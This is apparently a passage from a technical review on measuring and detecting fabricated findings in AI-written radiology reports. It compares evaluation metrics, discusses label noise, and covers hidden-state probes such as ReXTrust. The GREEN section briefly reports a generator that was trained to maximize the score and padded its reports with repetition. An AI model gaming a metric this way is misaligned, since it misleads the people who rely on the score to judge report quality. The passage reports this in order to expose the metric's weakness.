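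RadFact can also check locations if the generator draws boxes on the image to show where its findings are. A sentence passes this check if at least half of the pixels in its boxes lie inside the boxes of the reference sentences that support it. Grounding precision is the share of correct sentences with boxes that pass. Spatial precision is the share of all sentences with boxes, correct or not, that pass. On a private set of X-rays from US hospitals, MAIRA-2 scored 69% for grounding precision but 34% for spatial precision, because many of its boxes belonged to incorrect sentences.

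The location check could catch a real nodule that the generator puts in the wrong lung, even if the wording is vague. But it requires reference reports with boxes, which are scarce. MAIRA-2's training data included 72,226 grounded reports, and all but 3,183 of them came from the private collection.

On ordinary MIMIC-CXR reports without boxes, the reference report confirmed 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences. On IU-Xray, a public collection that Bannur and colleagues had kept out of training, it confirmed 71%. Some of the unconfirmed sentences are probably true but absent from the reference report, so the share that MAIRA-2 fabricates on MIMIC-CXR is probably lower than 47%.

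### GREEN: counting errors in a whole report

GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues developed, compares two complete reports in one step. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) reprints the prompt. The prompt contains both reports and instructions to count the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each of ReXVal's six categories and briefly describe each one. Ostmeier and colleagues gave GPT-4 this prompt for 100,000 pairs of reports, then trained a much smaller model on the answers so that hospitals can run it without sending reports to an outside company.

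The model also counts matched findings, which are those that the two reports share. The GREEN score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If there are no matched findings, the score is 0. Insignificant errors do not affect it.

The formula gives a missing finding and a false one the same weight. Suppose that a reference report contains seven findings, that three generators each write a report on the same scan, and that all of their errors are significant:

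| Report | Matched | Missing | False | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 3 + 1) = 0.50 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 / (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.50 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 / (7 + 0 + 7) = 0.50 |

Report B includes one correct finding that report A omits, but it has three false findings where report A has one. The two reports get the same score. Report C contains every finding in the reference report and an equal number of false ones. A report-level score therefore cannot replace a count of fabrications, and a higher score after a change to a generator does not mean that it fabricates less.

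GREEN's separate count of false findings is more relevant than its overall score. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, for example, compare generators by their GREEN scores but use the counts for each type of error to decide which dictionary features to edit.

Padding a report can also raise its GREEN score. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that trained a generator to maximize GREEN. The generator's reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. In the paper's own test, repeating each report raised the average score by 0.08.

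Researchers usually measure agreement between a metric and radiologists with Kendall's tau, which checks whether the metric and the radiologists rank each pair of reports in the same order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. On ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues found a tau of 0.63 between the GREEN score and the radiologists' total error counts. GREEN's own error count had a tau of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they report for agreement between radiologists.

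GREEN is about as good as a radiologist at estimating how many significant false findings a report contains. Its count differed from the average of six radiologists' counts by 0.36 false findings per report, while the individual radiologists differed from that average by 0.28 to 0.67. Its accuracy on false findings alone was only 0.34, but that measure counts only exact matches with the average. For training a probe, the bigger problem is that GREEN describes errors in free text without linking them to particular sentences.

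### CheXbert, RadGraph and RadCliQ

Older metrics extract terms from the generated and reference reports and compare them. CheXbert, for example, is a classifier that assigns a report labels from a fixed list of 14, most of them common chest abnormalities. If it finds pneumothorax in the generated report but not in the reference report, the generated finding is a candidate for a "fabricated" label. This is quick and takes little compute, but the list leaves out many conditions, and the labels don't include location or severity.

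RadGraph extracts a wider range of terms, including anatomy ("left lung") and observations ("opacity"). It also extracts the relations between terms and whether each observation is reported as present or absent. RadGraph-F1 combines precision and recall over these terms. Zhang and colleagues consider precision the most direct proxy for fabrication among the standard metrics, since it measures the share of medical terms in the generated report that also appear in the reference.

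Baharoon and colleagues compared the CheXbert and RadGraph metrics with radiologists' counts of significant errors on four sets of 50 ReXVal reports. Across the sets, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 for CheXbert and from 0.41 to 0.64 for RadGraph.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, by Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, gives examples of how these metrics fail. One reference report described several kinds of wear in a patient's neck. A clinician accepted a model's summary, "Cervical spondylosis", but the summary's RadGraph-F1 was 0 because it shared no terms with the report. Another model wrote "Pelvic asymmetry" about an X-ray that showed a destructive bone lesion. The clinician rejected this answer, yet it had a higher CheXbert similarity (0.653) than the correct answer about the neck (0.609). Mall and colleagues work for a company that develops radiology AI, and they chose these cases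 to support a metric of their own. Only two of their seven examples are chest X-rays, which CheXbert was built for.

RadCliQ combines CheXbert, RadGraph and two general measures of text similarity, using weights fitted to radiologists' error counts. On ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues report a tau of 0.61 between RadCliQ and the radiologists' total counts. Baharoon and colleagues obtained 0.12 to 0.35 on subsets of the same data, using a different implementation and counting only significant errors. RadCliQ gives one number per report, so it cannot label individual findings.

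### Metrics from 2026

Baharoon and colleagues' metric, CRIMSON, treats false findings more severely than GREEN does. When the reference report contains an abnormality that matters and the score is not negative, the formula is:

CRIMSON = (C − E) / W

C is the credit for matched findings, E is the total weight of the false findings, and W is the total weight of the findings in the reference report. The weights depend on urgency. Suppose all the findings in the GREEN example are abnormalities with a weight of 0.5, and the matched ones are correct in every detail. Report A then scores 0.43, report B scores 0.29, and report C scores 0, as would a draft that describes everything as normal. The ranking now reflects the number of fabrications, but the score still combines matched and false findings, so a report with three matched findings and no false ones would score 0.43, the same as report A.

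Baharoon and colleagues tested several metrics on 30 small sets of reports that three radiologists had ranked by quality. CRIMSON ranked all 30 sets correctly. GREEN ranked 10 correctly, but none of the three that tested whether a metric penalizes false findings. The comparison favors CRIMSON somewhat, because the same team designed the tests around problems CRIMSON was meant to solve.

Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch is better suited to labelling because it keeps a record of each finding. A language model first extracts the findings from each report separately. It then matches findings about the same thing, even if one report describes it as present and the other as absent. Fixed rules and the language model then compare the matched findings on ten attributes, including side, severity and certainty. RadMatch marks an abnormality in the generated report as unsupported if it has no match.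 If a matched finding has a wrong detail, RadMatch records which detail is wrong. An invented effusion therefore gets a different label from a real effusion reported with the wrong size, whereas both would count as fabricated under Hardy and colleagues' rule.

Radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 reports and confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. They saw each decision before judging it, so agreement might have been lower if they had read the reports independently. They agreed less often with its judgments of importance, rating as significant only 75 of the 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant.

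Splitting reports into findings did not make the error counts clearly more accurate. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model directly how many significant errors a report contained, its tau on ReXVal was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for RadMatch. RadMatch's advantage for training a probe is that it links every error to a particular finding.

### Comparing the metrics

Corbière and colleagues compared the metrics on ReXVal and three other collections of reports. RadEvalExpert contains 624 reports from three report generators. RadPref contains 200 reports, half from an image-reading model and half from a text model. Corbière and colleagues created the third collection, MetricEval-BodyCT, which contains 300 CT reports with errors inserted by a language model. The table shows Kendall's tau between each metric and radiologists' error counts. The last column uses only their counts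 of hallucinated findings, which are findings absent from the reference report.

| | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | Body CT, significant errors | Body CT, hallucinated findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
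| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 | – |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Every metric does much worse on RadEvalExpert than on ReXVal. Part of the difference comes from counting only significant errors, which are harder to agree on. Even so, good results on ReXVal, which contains no generated reports, are weak evidence that a metric works on them. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert also falls from 0.27 to 0.10 when only reports on the same scan are compared.

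The last column directly tests whether a report-level score can replace a count of fabrications. GREEN's 0.16 suggests that it cannot, although the test puts GREEN at a disadvantage because its developers trained it mainly on chest X-rays. RadMatch comes closest to matching a second radiologist but still falls well short.

Tau depends only on the order of the reports, so a high tau does not guarantee that the labels are correct. RadMatch reached almost the same tau on ReXVal with different language models, but the number of errors it found ranged from 1.40 to 1.62 per report.

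### How much radiologists agree

Radiologists agree much more about whether a finding is supported than about whether an error is significant. On the CT reports, the tau between two radiologists was 0.82 for the number of hallucinated findings but only 0.40 for the number of significant errors. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists graded generated chest X-ray reports using the same definitions of risk and error, and gave the same grade to 55% of them (kappa 0.303, usually considered only fair agreement).

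It therefore makes sense to label fabrication first and severity separately, so that disagreement about severity does not affect the fabrication labels. Severity still has to be recorded because, as *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) points out, a single score may penalize a dangerous error and a harmless one equally. The benchmark ReEvalMed tests metrics for this problem with 200 pairs of reports that differ in a clinically significant way and 200 that differ harmlessly.

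### Where the labels go wrong

Reference reports leave out things that are on the scan. Corbière and colleagues describe a generated CT report that mentioned a tube running from the esophagus into the stomach. RadMatch counted the tube as a significant false finding because the reference report did not mention it. But the patient had a breathing tube, and such patients often have a feeding tube as well, so the finding may well have been correct. Radiologists are especially inconsistent about reporting minor findings, such as wear in the spine, so CRIMSON gives these a weight of zero.

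Reference reports can also be wrong. Mall and colleagues cite an evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology in which participants rated radiologists' reports as clinically acceptable 79.6% of the time. Reports rated unacceptable did not necessarily contain false statements. But if a radiologist overlooks a nodule and the generator reports it, the finding will be labelled "fabricated" even though it is correct.

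References to earlier scans can also cause labelling errors. If a reference report describes heart size only as "unchanged", it neither confirms nor contradicts a generated statement that the heart size is normal. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the statement is "partially entailed" and so counts as fabricated. They avoided most of these cases by selecting 508 MIMIC-CXR studies whose reports made few references to earlier scans. Labels for ordinary MIMIC-CXR reports are probably less accurate, since most of those reports mention earlier scans.

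How to label partial entailment is partly a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues count it as fabricated when they compare a sentence with the reference report, but as support when they compare it with other reports from the same generator. This difference is reasonable because a generator often changes small details from one attempt to the next. But a probe trained on the first convention learns from a mixture of invented diseases and slightly wrong measurements. Keeping the three original answers would let researchers test the probe on each group separately.

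Some datasets avoid the reference report's gaps by inserting known errors into a correct report. This produces exact labels, but the errors may not resemble real ones. In MetricEval-BodyCT, a language model was supposed to insert only clinically significant errors, but radiologists who did not know which errors had been inserted rated 29% of the errors they found as significant. The surrounding text is also unusually accurate. According to RadMatch, the edited CT reports conveyed 90% of the more urgent findings, compared with 20% for the model-written chest X-ray reports in RadEvalExpert.

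A probe trained on inserted errors could also learn to detect edited text rather than fabrication. The generator did not produce the false words, so its hidden states while processing them may differ from those when it fabricates a finding itself.

### How label errors limit AUROC

Label errors limit the AUROC that a detector can appear to have. Suppose the clinicians' labels in Zhang and colleagues' check are correct, and a detector scores every fabricated sentence higher than every grounded one. If researchers test this detector using GPT-4's labels for the same sentences, errors in those labels can lower its measured AUROC below 1.

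Of the sentences that GPT-4 labelled as fabricated, 81% really are (179 of 221). Of those that it labelled as grounded, 86% really are (279 of 326). AUROC compares a random sentence from the first group with a random sentence from the second, which gives four possibilities:

| Sentence labelled fabricated | Sentence labelled grounded | Chance of this pair | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
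| Really fabricated | Really grounded | 0.693 | 1 |
| Really fabricated | Really fabricated | 0.117 | 0.5 |
| Really grounded | Really grounded | 0.163 | 0.5 |
| Really grounded | Really fabricated | 0.027 | 0 |

The measured AUROC is 0.693 + 0.5 × (0.117 + 0.163) = 0.83. A perfect detector would appear to make a substantial number of mistakes, all of which are really GPT-4's. The same reasoning gives a formula for imperfect detectors:

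measured AUROC = 0.5 + 0.67 × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would therefore measure about 0.77.

A perfect detector would score lower against these labels when fabrications are rare. If only 10% of sentences were fabricated and GPT-4 made errors at the same rates, about 60% of its "fabricated" labels would be wrong, and a perfect detector would score only 0.69. Detectors evaluated with noisy labels could therefore appear to get worse as report generators improve and fabricate less.

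These calculations assume that GPT-4's errors are random and unrelated to the detector's scores, which may not hold for a trained probe. ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.875 on similar labels from GPT-4o, above the ceiling of 0.83. GPT-4o may have made fewer errors than GPT-4, particularly since Hardy and colleagues gave it single findings instead of whole sentences. Or its errors may follow a pattern, such as treating certain phrases as unsupported, and the probe may have learned that pattern along with the real signal. In that case, part of the 0.875 reflects agreement with GPT-4o and not with the X-ray. Testing this would require labels that radiologists had made by looking at the scans, because labels from the same language model would contain the same errors.

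## Training a probe on a report generator's hidden states

Once every finding has a label, a probe can be trained to predict the labels from the generator's hidden states. The procedure has few steps, but each involves a choice that can affect the result. ReXTrust (2024) is a useful example because its developers describe each step. Later studies, mostly of general images or plain text, test other choices.

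### The steps in order

1. Generate reports. Hardy and colleagues ran MedVersa on 2,347 chest X-ray studies from 289 patients in the test portion of MIMIC-CXR.
2. Split the reports into findings and label each one. GPT-4o compared every finding with the reference report.
3. Save the hidden states of each finding's tokens. In MedVersa, each state contains 4,096 numbers.
4. Choose a layer. ReXTrust uses layer 16.
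5. Pool the tokens, which means combining their hidden states or scores into one score for the finding. ReXTrust uses a small attention network and then takes an average.
6. Train the probe to match the labels. The training set contained 231 patients with 1,923 studies.
7. Test the probe on different patients. The test set contained the other 58 patients, with 424 studies.

ReXTrust's network first shrinks each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and adds a code for the token's position in the finding. A self-attention step with eight heads then mixes information between the finding's tokens. The network averages the outputs over the tokens, passes the average through one more layer and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. These layers contain about 8.4 million learned weights, roughly 2,000 times as many as a linear probe would need for the same states.

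### Preparing the examples

A probe should learn from errors that the generator made itself. CH-Wang and colleagues tested the alternative, which is to create errors artificially by editing correct text or its source. They then measured how well the probes detected a model's own errors in three writing tasks:

| Task | F1, trained on the model's own errors | F1, trained on artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
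| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Replies in a conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The gap for news summaries is partly due to a smaller set of artificial examples. But the reverse test gave a much worse result. The news probe trained on the model's own errors had an F1 of 0.17 on artificial ones.

The generator has to make enough errors for the probe to learn from. CH-Wang and colleagues had their model choose at random between its two or so most probable tokens at each step, and adjusted the prompts until the output contained both sound and unsupported text. For a clinical probe, it is probably safer to generate more reports with the settings the hospital will use, since random sampling may produce errors the deployed generator would not make. The generator should also not have been trained on the scans, because it may make fewer errors on scans whose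 reports it has already learned.

Splitting sentences into findings is hard when a finding's words are not adjacent. In "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", other terms separate "no evidence of" from "pleural effusion". A developer can use the states from the shared opening words and each finding's own disease term, or rewrite each finding as its own sentence, feed it back through the model, and use those states instead. The second option keeps each finding's words together, but the generator never wrote the new sentence, so its states may differ from the original ones.

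In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by labelling only passages that appear word for word in the output, mainly names, dates and citations. This works less well for radiology, where a false finding is often a wrong combination of ordinary words.

### Choosing a layer

Hardy and colleagues trained versions of ReXTrust on layers 0 to 32 of MedVersa and found that performance levelled off near layer 16. The signal often becomes strong about halfway through a network. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes on three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of factual questions and claims, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen.

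The pattern is not universal. CH-Wang and colleagues reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4. *HALP*, which tested eight vision-language models, found that probes on Gemma 3 kept improving up to the last layer, while those on Molmo were best halfway through. *HALP* suggests that the last layers of some models may specialize so much in choosing the next token that they lose other information. Obeso and colleagues still obtained good results with a probe placed 95% of the way through the network.

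Trying several layers for each new generator therefore makes sense, but the choice should not depend on the test data. Aiersilan reports results from the best of about 30 layers for each model, apparently chosen on the same 80 or so examples used for testing. Some layers will do well on so few examples by luck, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. This matters less for ReXTrust, because its performance hardly changes beyond layer 16.

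A detector can also combine several layers. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trains a separate linear probe on each layer, selects up to ten that work well together, and trains a final classifier on their scores. On one set of questions about images, this raised the AUROC for Llama 3.2 from 0.817 with a single-layer probe to 0.860. The two methods also pool tokens differently, so combining layers may not explain the whole gain. CH-Wang and colleagues found that combining layers improved only slightly on the best single layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

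### Pooling a finding's tokens

Suppose that a patient has a small pleural effusion on the left and the generator writes "There is a small right pleural effusion." Only one word is wrong. A probe that scores each token separately might produce these (invented) scores:

| There | is | a | small | right | pleural | effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

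The average and the last token's score are both 0.20, and the maximum is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum would catch the error. However, a single stray score can make the maximum flag a correct finding, and longer findings have more tokens that could produce one. Averaging is steadier and should work well when the whole finding is invented. The last token is convenient because attention has already gathered information there from the earlier words, but the probe then depends on a single state.

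Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, makes little difference. ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.875 with attention and 0.868 for a version that scored each token independently and averaged the scores. When CH-Wang and colleagues tested how well probes marked the exact unsupported words, attention raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.54 for news and from 0.77 to 0.79 for conversation, but made no difference for restaurant descriptions.

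The evidence on averaging over tokens versus using only the last one is less direct. Miyazato and colleagues compared two earlier detectors, one that used only the last token and one that added an average over all tokens. The second had a higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.071. But it also used a larger classifier, and the two detectors may not have used the same layer.

A probe can also use tokens outside the finding. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to mark false passages in text that vision-language models wrote about images. Replacing the linear classifier with a small two-layer network helped slightly, but condensing the image tokens' states into a shorter list and adding an attention step between that list and the text helped much more. ReXTrust uses only the finding's own tokens, so it depends on whatever image information has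 already reached them. Adding image tokens seems promising for radiology, where the image determines whether a finding is true.

### Training and testing

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its average cross-entropy loss. The loss is −log(score) for a fabricated finding and −log(1 − score) for a grounded one. A grounded finding therefore gives a loss of 4.6 if its score is 0.99 but only 0.9 if its score is 0.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

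If grounded findings greatly outnumber fabricated ones, a probe can achieve a low training loss by giving every finding a low score. Hardy and colleagues therefore trained ReXTrust on both kinds about equally often. This should have little effect on the ranking of findings, but the scores no longer match real probabilities. If 20% of findings in practice are fabricated, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 20% chance of fabrication, not 50%.

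A larger probe may not perform better than a linear one. Aiersilan compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs differed by at most about 0.01 in each. The linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000. A clinical probe is likely to score much lower, because these datasets supplied matched pairs of true and false answers that the models had not written themselves. The result still supports starting with a linear probe, which has fewer weights and is therefore less likely to fit accidental patterns in a few thousand findings.

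The training and test sets must contain different patients, not just different findings. ReXTrust's 58 test patients had about seven studies each. With the same patient in both sets, the probe could have done well by recognizing the patient's pacemaker or the way MedVersa describes it. Hardy and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by patient. Within the training set, they used five-fold cross-validation. They trained five versions of the probe, each on four fifths of the data, checked each on the remaining fifth, and averaged the weights.

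### How well ReXTrust works

On the test patients, ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.875 over all findings, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.862 to 0.888. Its AUROC was 0.896 on findings that GPT-4o graded as clinically significant. RadFlag, which generates the report repeatedly and checks whether each finding recurs, scored 0.800 over all findings, and the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.736. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, since findings from the same patient tend to be similar and there were only 58 patients.

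The version without attention scored 0.868, also much better than RadFlag and entropy. Most of the signal is therefore available in the states of individual tokens and does not require an elaborate probe. It is still unclear whether a linear probe would do equally well, because the simpler version may have kept some of ReXTrust's other layers.

Performance varied widely between findings. Hardy and colleagues report F1 scores for clinically significant findings that contain particular words:

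| Word in the finding | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Edema | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Consolidation | 0.70 | 0.59–0.80 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Left | 0.66 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.62 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Atelectasis | 0.60 | 0.45–0.75 |
| Tube | 0.58 | 0.40–0.73 |

These scores cover only the findings on which the detector was most confident, those with scores in the top or bottom quarter. Results for all findings would probably be worse. The published figures match simple proportions, such as 109 of 176 for pneumothorax and 23 of 40 for tubes, which suggests that this kind of F1 equals accuracy here. If so, ReXTrust was wrong about roughly four in ten of the pneumothorax and tube findings on which it was most confident. These weaknesses are serious because a pneumothorax or a misplaced breathing tube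 can be an emergency.

The way Hardy and colleagues calculated the scores may be part of the problem. Suppose they treated every finding in the top quarter as flagged, and only 12% of the statements about pneumothorax were fabricated. A perfect detector would put all the fabrications in the top quarter, but its accuracy over the two quarters would be only 74%, because more than half of the top quarter would still be grounded. ReXTrust's 62% would then look less bad, though still far from perfect.

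The generator may also represent some conditions poorly. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear probe could tell from a model's hidden state whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax. On the SIIM dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 for three related models, so the information was present but incomplete. On another dataset, part of the signal came from the chest drains used to treat the condition.

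Hardy and colleagues give four examples of ReXTrust's scores. It gave high scores to two fabricated statements, "small right apical pneumothorax" (0.89) and one about the position of a breathing tube (0.96). It gave low scores to two statements that a condition was absent, one correct and the other a false denial of consolidation (0.08). All four scores fit the shortcut that the labels allow, which is to rate positive statements as likely fabricated and negative ones as safe, but four examples cannot establish that ReXTrust uses it.

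### Before the model starts writing

A developer also has to decide when to read the hidden states. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes two standard points for short answers: just before the model writes the answer, and near the end of the answer, once the model has processed it. For long reports, a third option is to read them at every token.

*HALP* tests the earliest readings. Its data consist of 10,000 questions about images from six general benchmarks, and two thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers. GPT-4 judged whether each of the eight models' answers contained a hallucination. For each model, three-layer neural networks then tried to predict this label from three early readings:

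| Reading | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image encoder's output, averaged over the image | 0.69 |
| Last image token, final layer | 0.69 |
| End of the question, final layer | 0.87 |

The higher score at the end of the question is unsurprising, because the language model has by then processed both the image and the request. Seven of the eight models scored 0.90 or more at this point after rounding, but FastVLM scored 0.61. Each reading takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

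Some of this performance probably comes from recognizing which questions are difficult. The benchmarks include trick questions and mathematics as well as simple questions about objects, and a probe can score well by learning which kinds usually lead to errors. When *HALP* groups the questions by type, the average AUROC is 0.88 for objects, 0.80 for attributes such as color, and 0.71 for relationships. A report generator receives nearly the same request every time, so a probe could not use differences between questions. *HALP* also describes a training set and a validation set but no test set. It balanced the two sets by type of hallucination but did not separate them by image, so the same image may appear in both if a benchmark has several questions about it.

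An early probe could still identify scans that a generator is likely to describe badly, and send them directly to a radiologist.

Early readings can also predict what the image shows, rather than whether the answer will be false. *MedProb* (2026) does this for medical image questions. Its linear probe at layer 16 was sometimes right when the model's written answer was wrong. In one example, the model correctly described a lobulated shape and a cartilage-like color, then inferred a disease that was not there. A similar probe on a report generator could supply the list of abnormalities needed to check a draft for omissions. However, the written answers were better than the probe's on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

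### While the model is writing

Obeso and colleagues built probes that score each token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as a nonexistent court case or a wrong date. They had several models write long answers to factual questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check and label each entity. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

The label applies to a whole passage, but often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie entirely in the last digits. Training every token to match the label would teach the probe that "born in" is suspicious. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two costs:

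L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

CE is cross-entropy, yᵢ and pᵢ are the label and score of token i, and yₛ is the label of passage s. The first sum covers every token, and the weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled passage and 1 for all others. The second sum uses only the highest score in each passage, so it is small when at least one token in each false passage scores high and every token in each true passage scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from all tokens to the highest-scoring token in each passage. This method would suit findings such as "small right pleural effusion", where a single word can be wrong.

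The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Adding LoRA, a set of small trainable adjustments to the language model's earlier layers, raised the AUROC to 0.90. The probes did about as well on answers to medical questions from HealthBench, which was not in their training data (0.87 and 0.91). *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also scores individual tokens, using small neural networks, and it too is limited to entities.

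Unlike a linear probe, LoRA changes the language model and can therefore change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities, which kept the changes very small with little loss in detection performance. For a medical product, even a small change to the generator might require new safety tests. A developer could avoid retesting the generator by using the altered model only to check reports that the original model had written, but that would take more computing power.

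The best of these probes found only about 70% of the false entities at a false positive rate of 10%, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold, but reducing errors substantially this way also lost about half of the correct answers.

Obeso and colleagues' results may not carry over to X-ray reports, because their probes were trained to detect claims that are false about the world rather than claims that contradict a source. Pleural effusion is a real condition, but a report that mentions it can still contradict the patient's scan. The training method could still be useful with labels based on scans. They also found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. A probe for reports should therefore be trained on full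 reports, even though short questions about X-rays are easier to label.

A score for each token is mainly useful if the system can act on it immediately, for example by stopping and rewriting the sentence. A token's own hidden state exists only after the model has chosen the token, so preventing a false word would require probing the hidden state of the token before it. Radiologists normally see a draft only when it is complete, so there is little reason to flag errors sooner. ReXTrust scores each finding as a whole, which uses all of the finding's words and matches the unit that a radiologist would check.

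### Reports written from patient records

When a model writes from a patient's record, the source is text, so methods developed for news and other documents may apply. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses an "observer" model to check text that another model has written. The observer processes the source followed by the text, and a linear probe reads the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. In each test item, the source either supported the text's last sentence or did not.

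On two collections of news articles, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. These results are probably too optimistic, because the false sentences were written by a language model told to add a made-up detail. O'Neill and colleagues also created a harder test from short stories, half of which end with a sentence that contradicts the first. In one, a man who has been bald for ten years goes to the barber for a haircut. F1 fell to 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer, and the best result with a 27-billion-parameter one was 0.84. The score of 0.75 is not much better than the 0.67 that flagging every ending as false would have given.

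Clinical notes contain many of the errors that are harder to detect, such as the false denials Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes. Training the observer on correct text from the same field may be an inexpensive remedy. After O'Neill and colleagues trained the smaller observer on 1,000 correct stories, a new probe reached 0.89 instead of 0.75. A hospital could try the same with notes that clinicians have already checked.

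The observer's probe may partly measure whether text is new. O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, and the passages with the lowest scores were mostly repetitive. A note that copied an outdated medication list from the record might therefore look safe.

An observer also does not require access to the model that wrote the text, so a hospital with a closed note-writing product could run an open model as the observer. Other results suggest that this reduces detection performance only slightly. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal AUROC on text from other models, and CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant difference when smaller or larger models processed the same text. Since the observing model did not write the text in these tests, the signal must come at least partly from comparing the text with the source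 or with general knowledge, and not entirely from something that happens only inside a model while it fabricates. All of these tests used text alone, and an observer for X-ray reports would also have to process the image.

*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) is the closest study of clinical documents. It used 200 hospital discharge summaries, half written by doctors and half by a language model. Two medical experts had marked every statement that the record of the hospital stay did not support. Unsupported passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the generated ones. The doctors may have known things that were not in the record, so their unsupported statements are not necessarily false.

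Xiao and colleagues ran each summary through a language model twice, once with the record and once without it, and measured how much the record changed the model's predictions. One of their measures, for a token tᵢ, is:

PMIᵢ = log P(tᵢ | record, earlier text) − log P(tᵢ | earlier text)

If the record mentions metoprolol, a heart drug, and this raises the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.30, the measure is log(15), or about 2.7. If the record does not mention the drug and the probability stays at 0.02, the measure is zero, which suggests that the word came from patterns learned in training. A classifier combined up to 886 such measures, including summaries of the hidden states and of attention to the record. It did not read the raw hidden states, so its results are only indirect evidence about the probes described above. The most consistently useful measure was similar to the one in the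 example, but used the record's effect on the model's raw output scores before they were converted into probabilities.

With BioMistral, a medical language model, the AUROC was 0.89 on the doctors' summaries and 0.88 on the generated ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall, fell from 0.55 on the doctors' summaries to 0.23 on the generated ones. Guessing would give 0.07 and 0.02, so the classifier was useful on both, but false alarms were a much bigger problem in the generated summaries, where errors were rarer. The generated summaries contained only about 114 unsupported passages, so the results are imprecise.

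The classifier did much better than eight other methods, but we can't learn much about ordinary probes from this comparison. Only one of the eight was a probe on raw hidden states, and it was trained to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, not the experts' labels. Training a probe directly on those labels would be a fairer test, although 200 summaries may be too few. According to Xiao and colleagues, these summaries make up the only public collections of clinical summaries in which experts have marked the unsupported passages.

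## Choosing between hidden states, token probabilities, repeated sampling and separate verifiers

A probe requires the generator's weights and labelled findings for training, and many hospitals have neither. The alternatives are to use the probabilities the generator assigned to each word, compare several reports it generates from the same scan, or have a second model check the finished report.

### Token probabilities

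Commercial interfaces commonly expose a model's token probabilities even when they hide everything else, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026). A detector can compute two quantities from them at each step t. One is the negative log-probability of the token that the model wrote, −log P(yₜ), which is high when the token was unlikely. The other is the entropy of the whole distribution over the vocabulary, which is high when the model spread its probability over many tokens:

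Hₜ = −Σ_w P(w) log P(w)

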